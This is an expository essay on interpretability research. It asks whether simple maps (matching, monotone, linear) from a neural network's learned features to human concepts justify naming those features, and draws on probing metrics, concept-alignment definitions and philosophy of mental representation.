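# Simple mappings from learned features to human concepts, and whether they preserve meaning

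## Learned features, human concepts and the maps between them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind modern language and image systems. A neural network turns an input, such as the text of a review, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but a training procedure sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate results represent. These results, called activations, form a long list of numbers at each layer for every input. To interpret the list, researchers often look for a number that rises and falls with something people have a word for, and then use that word as the number's name. This practice is called name transfer, and whether it is sound depends on what people can conclude from a simple relation between the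 number and what the word describes.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next letter), without telling it which reviews were favourable. The network updated a list of 4,096 numbers as it processed a text. A single cut-off on one of these numbers classified test film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% when all 4,096 were used. The researchers named this number the sentiment unit.

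The sentiment unit is a feature, meaning a quantity that a network computes internally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists as features single neurons, directions (fixed weighted sums of many activations), entries in a learned dictionary, and parts of circuits. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect behaviour associated with it. The looser sense is more useful for examining name transfer because it leaves open whether a feature deserves a name.

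A human concept is a variable that people name and label, such as "positive sentiment". *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) treats a concept as a yes-or-no function on inputs, defined in practice by human experts' labels. Graded concepts, such as a star rating, work the same way but can take more than two values. People don't all understand the same labels, though. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) points out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

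### Four families of maps

Suppose people rate the sentiment $c$ of three reviews as 0 for a complaint, 0.5 for a lukewarm review and 1 for a rave. A network processes the same reviews and has features $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_d$. The relation between these features and $c$ can come from a strict family or a permissive one.

| Family | Formula | Example on the three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | $z_j = c$, with a separate feature for each concept | One feature holds 0, 0.5, 1 |
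| Monotone | $z_j = m(c)$, where $m$ always rises or always falls | One feature holds 0.1, 0.2, 5 |
| Linear | $c = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d + b$ | Two features hold (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), and $0.5z_1 - 0.5z_2 + 0.5$ gives 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Arbitrary nonlinear | $c = g(z_1, \dots, z_d)$ for any function $g$ | One feature holds 0, 2, 1, and $1.75z - 0.75z^2$ gives 0, 0.5, 1 |

The families are listed from less freedom to more, but a later family does not always contain the earlier ones. With one feature, a linear map with a nonzero slope is a special case of a monotone map. With thousands of features, a linear map is far more flexible. In the linear example, neither feature can rank the three reviews by itself, because each gives two of them the same value, but their sum puts all three in the right order. Given more features than reviews, a linear map can usually reproduce any labels, even random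 ones.

The formulas also differ in direction. The matching and monotone formulas give the feature in terms of the concept, so the feature can contain no other information. The linear and nonlinear formulas give the concept in terms of the features, which may also contain much unrelated information. Much of the trouble with name transfer comes from establishing this second, weaker relation and then describing it as if it were the first.

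### Measuring a match

Because a flexible map can fit almost anything, researchers fit it on one part of the labelled data and test it on a held-out part. A map that has only memorised labels fails this test. Success on held-out data is called decodability. But the held-out data normally come from the same collection as the rest, so a map can also pass by relying on a coincidental pattern that runs through the whole collection instead of on the concept.

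Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. For $n$ inputs it is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(z_i - \mu_z)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_z \sigma_c},$$

where $z_i$ and $c_i$ are the feature and the concept on input $i$, $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1. The monotone feature in the table, with values 0.1, 0.2 and 5, has a correlation of 0.87 with sentiment even though it ranks the reviews perfectly. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values by their ranks, and gives that feature a 1.

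AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) also depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two positive reviews score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive review scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it is a natural test for a monotone link.

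AUROC is a poor test of a feature's name when the concept is rare. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) randomly deleted half of each concept's positive labels and checked whether the match between neuron and concept got noticeably worse, as it should. Correlation fell noticeably for 99% of neurons, but AUROC with the concept as the label did so for only 53%. If 20 reviews in 10,000 are positive and a feature ranks them all on top, the AUROC is 1. With ten of those labels removed, it is still about 0.9995, because the ten mislabelled reviews are far outnumbered by the nearly ten thousand correctly labelled as negative. A name that covers only half of what drives the feature can therefore score about as well as the right name.

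### The assumption

Naming a feature after a concept it matches assumes that if some map from a given family of simple maps links the two closely on a set of labelled inputs, including held-out ones, then the feature means the concept. Meaning the concept requires more than matching it on those inputs. Someone who reads the name "positive sentiment" expects the feature to respond to sentiment in other kinds of text too, and to ignore whatever merely accompanies sentiment in the data.

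*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example of a score that matches a concept perfectly but also changes with something else. Let $T$ be the reviewer's verdict on a restaurant's service and $N$ the verdict on its food, each 0 or 1. Food is a nuisance attribute, which means it is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Compare two scores, $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the second score is 0 or 0.5 when the service was bad and 1 or 1.5 when it was good, so a cut-off at 0.75 recovers $T$ without error and both scores have an AUROC of 1. Yet $s_2$ rises when the food improves and the service stays the same. If food and service always agree in the data, $s_2 = 1.5T$ on every available review, and no statistic computed from those reviews can distinguish a pure service score from a mixed one.

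The assumption is easy to confuse with three other claims. One is that the activations contain information about the concept. This is a weak claim, since the letters of a review also contain information about its sentiment, but the third letter is not a sentiment feature. Barez and colleagues add that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Another claim is that the network uses the feature, and for the sentiment unit there is direct evidence of this. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable to match, although some of the negative ones still included praise. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, but it does not show that "sentiment" is the right name for the unit. A unit equal to $s_2$ could steer the output just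 as effectively while mixing service with food.

The remaining claim, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks encode concepts linearly. It concerns the geometry of activations, and it can hold even when a researcher has picked the wrong name for a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear maps from its activations to "black piece" or "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linear encoding. Maps to "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. Since the players alternate, "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next. The network did encode the pieces linearly, but in terms of a variable the researchers had not tried first.

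### Where researchers take the step

In probing, a researcher starts with a concept, collects texts labelled for it, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. *Represented but misread* (2026) matches it with decoding analysis in neuroscience. If the probe does well on held-out texts, researchers name the direction defined by its weights after the concept. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) does this for the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, and follows the "sentiment direction" layer by layer through sentences such as "You never fail", where the sentiment depends on a negation. Such sentences are a sensible test because a feature that responded only to gloomy words like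 "fail" would get them wrong.

Sparse dictionary learning goes the other way, from feature to concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It yields thousands of unnamed entries, called latents. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description. To check the description, researchers compare the latent's activations with those a language model predicts from the description alone. They often use rank correlation, on a sample made up half of top-activating texts and half of random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this sampling is lenient towards names that are too broad. When they added random false labels to double the number of positive labels for a concept, the rank correlation fell for only 60% of neurons. They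 give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Every picture that activates it shows both a pet and an animal, so a check confined to those pictures cannot determine which name is better. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects to the step from feature to concept itself, which it describes as critical and often left implicit. People's ability to label a feature does not establish that it corresponds to a concept they reason with, or that the label captures what the feature does in the computation.

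INVERT, a method from Bykov and colleagues, uses concept scores to name neurons automatically. It computes the AUROC between a neuron and each candidate in a list of concepts and their logical combinations, then names the neuron after the candidate with the highest score. The method was tested on the output neurons of three image classifiers, where the correct name is known because training assigned each neuron a class. INVERT found the correct name 73% to 87% of the time, compared with about 19% for an older method based on overlap between image regions. Neurons in the middle of a network have no known correct name. For one of them, INVERT gave "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" with an AUROC of 0.96. When the settings required a more common concept, it gave "public transport or motor vehicle, and not car" with an AUROC of 0.82. Both scores are far above chance, and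 the data don't show which label is the neuron's meaning.

A related score applies to networks that engineers build to reason through named concepts. There the usual figure is concept accuracy, the agreement between learned concepts and human labels. Marconato and colleagues consider it insufficient because it overlooks concept leakage, in which a supposedly interpretable feature carries information about something other than its named concept: features trained to give an object's shape and size may also reveal its position. They propose a stricter condition, concept alignment, under which a feature depends on one human concept only, and monotonically. (The phrase has a broader use as well. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mean by it that AI systems and people should understand the world through the same concepts, and they cite an image classifier that learned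 the label "wolf" from the snow behind the wolves.)

### What a simple map might be trusted for

Researchers have three different reasons for preferring simple maps, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Simple maps are easier for people to follow. Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a knob for each human concept and a display of the network's features. If turning up the sentiment knob always raises the same feature, the person can work out that the two correspond and predict the next change. The person can't do this if the feature jumps around as the knob turns, even when it depends only on sentiment. Testing this claim requires studies with people.

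A simple map also limits how much of the computation the decoder can do. A large enough probe could compute sentiment from the letters of a review alone, so its accuracy would reflect its own ability and would be little evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case in which, if the map may be complex enough, researchers can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of their choice. Restricting the probe lets us attribute its accuracy to the network, but it doesn't separate service from food, because $s_2$ already passes through the simplest possible map.

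A simple map may resemble the way a network uses its own activations. Units in a typical next layer begin by taking a weighted sum of activations, so a single later unit could directly pick up a quantity that a linear probe can extract. Neuroscientists reason in the same way about brains, and *Beyond linear regression* (2022) explains why they should be careful. A linear decoder may combine signals from all over the brain when no region receives them all, in which case only the experimenter reads the combined signal. It may also miss information that real neurons extract by nonlinear means. An artificial network is easier to check, since researchers can change the quantity the probe found and see whether the output changes.

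## The argument that a simple map lets names carry over

The most explicit defence of name transfer is based on what people can understand. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues asked when a feature can take the name of a human concept without changing what the name means. They start from communication. If a program's explanation of a decision gives no weight to the feature labelled "colour", a reader learns something from this only if the feature depends on what the reader means by colour.

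An object's size, shape and colour, together with many other factors, produce an image. A network turns the image into features, and a person turns the same image into concepts that already have names. Those names can carry over to the features if the features and concepts match in the right way, and most of the argument is about what kind of match is needed.

### Turning the knobs

The person with a knob for each concept and a display of the features can turn the size and colour knobs a few times, then write "size" and "colour" next to the numbers that changed. Turning a knob is an intervention because the person sets one factor and leaves the others alone, instead of waiting for images in which that factor happens to differ.

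If each feature depends on a single concept, matching features to concepts is also quick. For $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts, changing each concept once is enough. If the features are a complicated but reversible scrambling of the concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that the matching may take up to $2^\ell$ labelled examples. With 20 concepts, that is 20 changes compared with up to 1,048,576 labelled examples.

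The definition of concept alignment puts the thought experiment into symbols. Each feature $z_j$ that is supposed to be interpretable must have the form

$$z_j = \mu_j(c_{\pi(j)}, \varepsilon_j),$$

where $c_{\pi(j)}$ is the one concept that goes with feature $j$, $\mu_j$ is a function, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise that is independent of everything else. Two conditions apply:

- **D1.** As long as $c_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $z_j$ stays the same even when someone forcibly changes the other factors behind the input.
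- **D2.** Averaged over the noise, $\mu_j$ always rises or always falls as its concept rises.

D1 rules out a feature that blends colour with shape, because the person couldn't tell which of the two names to give it. The authors prove that it also rules out concept leakage. Several features may share a concept, for example when one holds a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. The noise term allows for imperfect training, so a feature may vary from input to input as long as its average changes in the right way.

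### Why D1 is not enough

D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, the property that each feature carries information about at most one factor. Many researchers have treated disentanglement as a sign of interpretability. Marconato and colleagues object that it allows any relation between a feature and its concept, including one that scrambles the order of the concept's values.

Suppose a feature has the values 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 at five levels of sentiment, from complaint to rave. Nothing except sentiment affects it, so D1 holds. The person turning the sentiment knob can see that this feature changes, but can't predict its next value. On a continuous scale, they couldn't even memorise the pattern. Another feature might have the values 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, which measure how far a review is from lukewarm. D1 holds again, but the feature has the same value for a complaint and a rave.

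D2 excludes both features. The reason for choosing monotone maps comes from an earlier paper, *GlanceNets* (2022), about networks that classify images through interpretable concepts. In it, Marconato, Passerini and Teso say that it is hard to define which maps preserve meaning but easy to give examples. Copying a concept's value preserves its meaning, and so does reordering the concepts or changing the units of each one. Monotone maps include all of these and many curves. The authors call the restriction conservative and say that some applications could relax it. In 2023 they added that some could tighten it.

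Monotonicity is therefore a cautious guess about what people can track, supported by examples rather than experiments on people, and doesn't follow from a theory of meaning. The guess is plausible, but the two excluded features fail for different reasons. The one that measures distance from lukewarm has lost information about sentiment. The shuffled one has lost none, since a table with five entries turns its values back into sentiment. It is arguably still a sentiment feature, but hard to read. D1 therefore limits what a feature can be about, and D2 mostly makes the feature easier to read.

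For a yes-or-no concept, D2 requires very little. Any feature whose average differs between "no" and "yes" is monotone, because with only two values the average can only rise or fall. Probes are usually trained on yes-or-no labels, and in those cases the argument for carrying over the name depends entirely on D1.

### Two scores and a knob for food

The pair of scores from *Decodability Is Not Validity* illustrates this. As before, $T$ is a reviewer's verdict on a restaurant's service and $N$ is the verdict on its food.

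| Service $T$ | Food $N$ | Score $T$ | Score $T + 0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 1. Turning the service knob from 0 to 1 raises either score by exactly 1, whatever the food was like, so both satisfy D2. Turning the food knob doesn't change the pure score, but it moves the mixed score by 0.5, half as much as the service knob does, so the mixed score fails D1.

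Correlation doesn't reliably expose the problem either, because it is highest in the data where the mixed score and a service score are hardest to tell apart. Suppose half the reviews in a collection praise the service. If the verdict on food agrees with the verdict on service half the time, the mixed score has a correlation of 0.89 with service. If they agree 90% of the time, the correlation is 0.98, and if they always agree, it is 1.

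Marconato and colleagues note that researchers usually transfer names by collecting or constructing inputs with concept labels, running the network on them, and looking for features that match the labels. They call this analogous to turning knobs. The analogy works for constructed inputs, such as ten drawings of the same square in ten sizes, but not for collected ones. In a collection of reviews, one that reports better service comes from a different customer, and the food was probably better too. The original argument for carrying over the name assumes interventions, but a good fit on collected data shows only correlations.

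Without a real knob, researchers who have labels for food can still narrow the gap by comparing reviews that agree about service but differ about food. *Decodability Is Not Validity* calls this kind of check discriminant evidence, a term from the theory of psychological measurement. The check works only if the collection contains such reviews and someone has thought to check food. Even then, customers who disliked the food may also have paid less or written more. Rewriting only the sentences about food comes closer to turning a knob.

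Even a perfect set of knobs in the thought experiment would cover only the concepts the person understands, while D1 covers every factor that affects the input, including those that nobody has a name for. A "size" feature might respond to some quirk of the camera as well as to size. If the quirk stays constant during the session, each knob behaves as it should, and the person labels the feature "size" even though it violates D1. Passing the test is good evidence of alignment with respect to the knobs that someone turned.

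### Concepts that come in groups

D1 as it stands also excludes some features that people understand. Suppose a person thinks of an object's position as a distance to the right and a distance up, while a network stores its distance from the corner and its angle. An object at (3, 4) has a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Moving it left to (0, 4) changes the distance to 4 and the angle to 90 degrees. Each of the network's features depends on both of the person's coordinates, but anyone who knows polar coordinates can follow the change.

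Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to groups of variables, which they call blocks. In block-wise alignment, each block of features depends on only one block of concepts, though variables may mix within a block. The person transfers one name per block, such as "position". The extension also covers a network that represents a single concept, such as shape, with separate on-or-off features for "square", "ellipse" and "heart".

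Inside a block, "always rises or always falls" no longer makes sense, so D2 instead requires that the map be reversible and that a person be able to simulate it, meaning that they can work out in their head how a change in the concepts changes the features. Whether they can depends on what they know and on which concepts share the block. According to the paper, probably no one could simulate a block that mixes "nose shape" with "sky colour", and which concepts belong together is a psychological question.

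Whether the mixed score counts as aligned now depends on the choice of blocks. Each of its four values, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, corresponds to one combination of service and food, so the map from the pair of verdicts to the score is reversible, and it is also easy to follow. The score fails D1 as a feature for "service", but it is block-wise aligned as a feature for the pair, and a fair name would be "verdict on the restaurant, with service counting double". This seems right, since the score always had a meaning and was only misnamed. But it also means that when a name fails, a broader one will often work. The authors know of no existing metric that suits the block-wise case.

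### Concepts that cause one another

The knobs so far don't affect each other, but many concepts do. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, as someone who understands temperature expects. Marconato and colleagues imagine a network with two temperature features, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and a feature for colour. When the person turns up the temperature, the metal in the image begins to glow, and all three features change. When the person changes only the colour, only the colour feature changes. The features respond as the person expects, so the names carry over.

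They then consider a network in which every map is aligned but the features have no influence on each other. It computes temperature and colour separately from the image. If the person heats the metal, both features change, as before. But if a researcher raises the temperature feature directly, the colour feature doesn't change. The person understands temperature to affect colour, but inside the network it doesn't. They conclude that alignment does not guarantee successful name transfer when the two causal structures are very different. They therefore also require causal abstraction, under which interventions on the concepts and on the features have corresponding effects.

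Whether the missing link counts against the name depends on how people use the name. If a thermometer and a camera are pointed at the same piece of metal, pushing up the thermometer's needle by hand doesn't redden the photograph, but the thermometer still measures temperature. Similarly, a name can still correctly describe what a feature measures, even though raising the "temperature" feature won't make the network act as if the metal were glowing.

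### How much alignment, and with whom

Marconato and colleagues don't claim that alignment is sufficient for understanding, since people can misread an explanation built from perfectly aligned features if they are distracted, confused or given too much of it. They also don't consider perfect alignment necessary. People communicate without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, so a small mismatch should do little harm, though how much is tolerable depends on the application. Alignment may also be needed only for the messages that people exchange. For example, software that sorts apples by ripeness needs a sound concept of red but not of blue.

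Tolerating small mismatches is reasonable, since a score of $T + 0.01N$ would mislead almost nobody. Limiting alignment to the values that occur in the data is riskier. If every review in a collection praises both the service and the food or neither, a change in food alone never occurs in the data, so $T + 0.5N$ cannot violate D1. The relaxed definition would then accept it as an aligned service feature, although the strict definition was useful for rejecting it.

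The 2022 paper matched features to the factors that generate the data, assuming that people understand some of them. A 2023 follow-up replaced those factors with the person's own vocabulary, because the two can differ. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some wavelengths that shape the image. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, so they judge ripeness by redness instead. The same feature can therefore be aligned for one person and not for another.

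Labels rarely come from the intended user. Researchers get them from paid annotators, existing datasets or language models, and Marconato and colleagues warn that such labels may omit a concept the user needs or combine several people's views under one word. They suggest training on generic labels and then adjusting the network with a small number of labels from the user. Without this adjustment, a feature that predicts the labels perfectly matches how the annotators use a word, which may differ from how the user does.

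### Movement in the same direction as a definition of meaning

Two papers from 2026 make preserving meaning part of a general theory of interpretability. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of words together with the set of objects that all those words describe. A translation preserves meaning if it picks out the same objects as the original, as "noir" does for "black". The mixed score passes this test, because a cut-off at 0.75 picks out exactly the reviews with good service.

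Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, look at changes instead. If a person gives an apple a size score of 1.3, the number tells us nothing by itself. But if the score goes up whenever the apple gets bigger, we learn what the person means by size. The authors define the meaning of a word for a person as the set of transformations that raise the person's score for it. A model preserves that meaning if its own score rises under all of them. With $c^h$ for the person's score, $c$ for the model's, $x$ for an input and $g(x)$ for the transformed input, the condition is

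$$c^h(g(x)) > c^h(x) \;\Rightarrow\; c(g(x)) > c(x).$$

The requirement doesn't fix how far the score rises, since units are a matter of convention. The authors call this requirement a symmetry, by analogy with physics, where a symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged. They derive ways to train and build interpretable models from this symmetry and two others, which require that a model's outputs depend only on the concepts it shares with the person, and that the model combine those concepts in ways the person can reason about.

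The condition resembles D2, except that it accepts only rising features. It has no counterpart to D1, because it restricts how the model's score changes when the person's score rises, but not when the person's score stays the same. The mixed score can therefore meet the condition even though it also depends on food. A transformation that turns bad service into good raises the mixed score by at least 0.5, even if it also ruins the food, because the score then goes from 0.5 to 1. The authors observe that, for a yes-or-no concept, their condition means scoring every object that has the property above every object that lacks it, which is an AUROC of 1. The rule that outputs must depend only on shared concepts doesn't rule out the mixed score, because food already affects the model's score for service.

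Finer labels allow less of this mixing. Let the person rate service at $k$ evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and let the model's score be $c^h + \alpha N$. Improving the service by one level while spoiling the food changes the score by $1/(k-1) - \alpha$, which must be positive. So $\alpha$ must be below 1 with two levels, below 0.25 with five, and below 0.01 with 101. Agreement about direction therefore comes close to guaranteeing D1 for a finely graded concept, provided that someone tries all the combinations, but it guarantees very little for yes-or-no labels.

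In practice nobody can try every transformation. Where the transformations are unavailable, Barbiero and colleagues propose treating any two objects in a dataset as an object and its transformed version. This brings back the earlier problem with collected reviews. If food and service always agree in the dataset, no two reviews differ on one but not the other, so the condition does not limit $\alpha$. When Barbiero and colleagues trained language models to use 623 named concepts, they checked this symmetry with an ordinary measure of decodability, the AUROC on held-out text averaged over the concepts.

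One of their experiments intervenes much more directly, by changing how red an image is. They took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies with more and more red in them, and tested whether three models that process both images and text ranked the copies correctly. All three rankings differed substantially from the true order, and two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. The authors then compared each test image with reference images of known redness, using Moondream2's internal representation, and recovered the order perfectly, so the representation contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect. This kind of experiment can refute a claim that a model's "red" follows redness, but it can't establish that the matching feature is specific to red, because nothing else varied. A feature for how vivid the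 colours are would probably have ranked the copies just as well.

Moving in the same direction is therefore too weak a test of shared meaning, even without nuisance attributes. If a fever is defined as a body temperature above 38 °C, everyone with a fever has a higher temperature than everyone without one, so a feature equal to body temperature satisfies the condition for the word "fever". A researcher with only fever labels would find an AUROC of 1 and name the feature "fever". But the feature also rises when a healthy person goes from 36 to 37 °C, which is not a fever. D1 reveals the mistake if someone varies the temperature of healthy people.

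## Philosophical accounts of when a state means what it correlates with

A feature whose value equals body temperature predicts fever perfectly without meaning "fever". Philosophers of mind have long debated what a state needs, besides correlating with something, to represent it. Neuroscientists faced the same question when they began training classifiers on brain scans.

### The decoder's dictum

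In a typical experiment, a person in a scanner looks at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict the tilt from the voxel values, then test it on scans they held back. The classifier is in effect a linear probe on a brain. If it does well, researchers often conclude that the brain region represents tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if people can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

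They argue that the dictum is false. They are willing to grant that information partly or wholly determines what a neural state represents, but they object that researchers seldom know which information a classifier has picked up, even in well-understood brain regions.

The primary visual cortex, V1, is such a region. Its neurons encode the orientation of lines, in columns about 2 mm across in humans, and classifiers decode orientation from it easily. But a typical voxel is more than 2 mm wide, too coarse to resolve the pattern across columns. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why decoding still works. Each voxel may happen to sample slightly more of one kind of column than another, V1's map of the visual field may favour lines that point towards the centre of gaze, or the classifier may be detecting activity caused by the edges of the striped patch. So the dictum leads to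 a true conclusion here, that V1 represents orientation, but the signal the classifier uses may have little to do with how V1 represents it.

Applying the dictum to motion would rank two visual areas in the wrong order, because motion can be decoded more accurately from the less specialised one. Most cells in the area called V5 or MT+ encode the direction of motion, and neuroscientists regard the area as specialised for motion. Fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to it. Yet in one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. A likely reason is that early visual areas have a bias in how they respond to different directions, which MT+ lacks.

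Failed decoding is also an unreliable guide to what a brain region represents. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain face-sensitive patches strongly represent the identity of the face an animal sees, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of those patches.

### Linear readout as a defence

Defenders of the dictum can point out that researchers chose linear classifiers because they are limited. The eye's output contains all the visual information the brain receives, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina alone, and its success would show nothing about what the retina represents. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum, which is roughly what a single neuron can do with its inputs. If a weighted sum recovers the tilt, a downstream neuron could recover it too, so the information is available to the brain as well as to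 the experimenter.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a biologically plausible classifier can still be "informationally greedy". It will use any combination of inputs that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination. They add that linear models of human decisions can perform surprisingly well even with more or less arbitrary weights.

Part of their case depends on the scanner and doesn't carry over to artificial networks, where a researcher can record every activation in a layer exactly and a probe can use the same numbers as the next layer. The point about greed does carry over, because a probe can still use information that the rest of the network doesn't. Suppose a layer has two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the only later unit connected to them computes $z_1 + z_2$. A linear probe can perfectly decode a concept equal to $z_1 - z_2$. But the later unit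 computes 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the difference between them doesn't affect anything the network does. The defence establishes that some possible unit could use the information, but this network doesn't contain that unit.

Linking decoding to behaviour helps to some extent. In one study, researchers could decode a shape's category from the lateral occipital cortex only on trials where the person answered correctly, but they could decode it from earlier visual areas whether or not the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues still don't consider such a link sufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with whatever the brain uses. They prefer tests of a psychological model. For example, signal detection theory predicts that people respond faster to stimuli far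 from the boundary between two categories, and two studies found faster responses when brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence than decoding accuracy because it concerns how the activity patterns are arranged as well as whether a classifier can separate them.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

The dispute is easier to follow with a vocabulary from Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a collaboration of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They distinguish four properties that an internal state may have:

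- It carries information if it depends statistically on something in the world.
- The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the layout is useful and the texture of the walls usually isn't.
- The information is in a usable format if later parts of the system could process it. The retina's output contains useful information about which objects are present, but in a form that needs much more processing.
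- The system actually uses the state if the state has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

Linear decodability is evidence about the first and third of these. It establishes that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, which is a claim about format. A small network described by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, makes the point concrete. The network receives four inputs, and part of its task is to determine whether the first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are the same. Suppose each is 0 or 1. The inputs obviously contain the answer, but no linear map can extract it. For any linear $f$,

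$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0),$$

so if both matching pairs score above a cut-off, at least one of the mismatched pairs does too. From this pair, the first layer computes $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are 0 if the pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Now $1 - h_1 - h_2$ is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". The layer has added no information about the inputs, but it has put the answer into a format that a linear map can extract, and a unit in the next layer does compute $h_1 + h_2$.

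Whether a format is usable depends on the user. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for people with the key. They add that a linear decoder can be too strict or too lenient as a stand-in for real neurons.

Some philosophical accounts don't rank one notion of representation above another, because different research projects need different ones. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task needs them only to be in a usable format. But a name such as "positive sentiment" usually appears in an explanation of what a network does, and such an explanation requires that the network actually use the state being named. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as a general problem for probing, which relies on correlations between states and the world and only sometimes uses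 interventions to check what a state does in the system.

### Too many contents and no mistakes

Accounts of meaning based on correlation face two older difficulties, and they affect features in networks just as much as neurons.

One problem with treating correlation as meaning is that a state correlates with many things at once. Some cells in V1 respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture. If carrying information is enough for representation, the cell represents all of them, and a researcher who calls it a "boundary detector" has chosen one of many descriptions that fit.

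How a system uses a state can rule out some of the things the state might mean. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a thing if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. The map helps its owner reach places but has no effect on any behaviour to do with ink, so it represents the streets.

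Behaviour can help identify what a state represents only when the candidate meanings matter to different behaviours. Part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey. Scientists have known this for decades but still disagree about whether the response represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Since the frog's prey are small moving objects, both descriptions explain the same strikes.

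The other difficulty is that pure correlation leaves no room for error. A frog that strikes at a moving piece of cardboard seems to have mistaken it for food. But the frog's brain state also correlates with "food or food-like cardboard", and if that is what the state means, the frog was right. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition of information, a state cannot carry false information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing were simply carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

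The same question arises for the sentiment unit. Its wrong classifications could be mistakes by a unit that represents sentiment, or correct responses by a unit that represents something close to it, such as enthusiastic wording. We can't use accuracy to decide between these, because counting a response as a mistake already assumes that the unit represents sentiment.

Baker and colleagues explain how a task can supply the missing standard for error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets. If correlation alone determined what the area represents, it would represent "face or outlet" and never be wrong. But its response to an outlet is an error if its job is to help identify other people. This standard depends on how researchers describe the task, and they can describe the same behaviour as serving several tasks.

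### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these ideas into tests for language models. The activations at some point in a model represent a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, if they carry information about that property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

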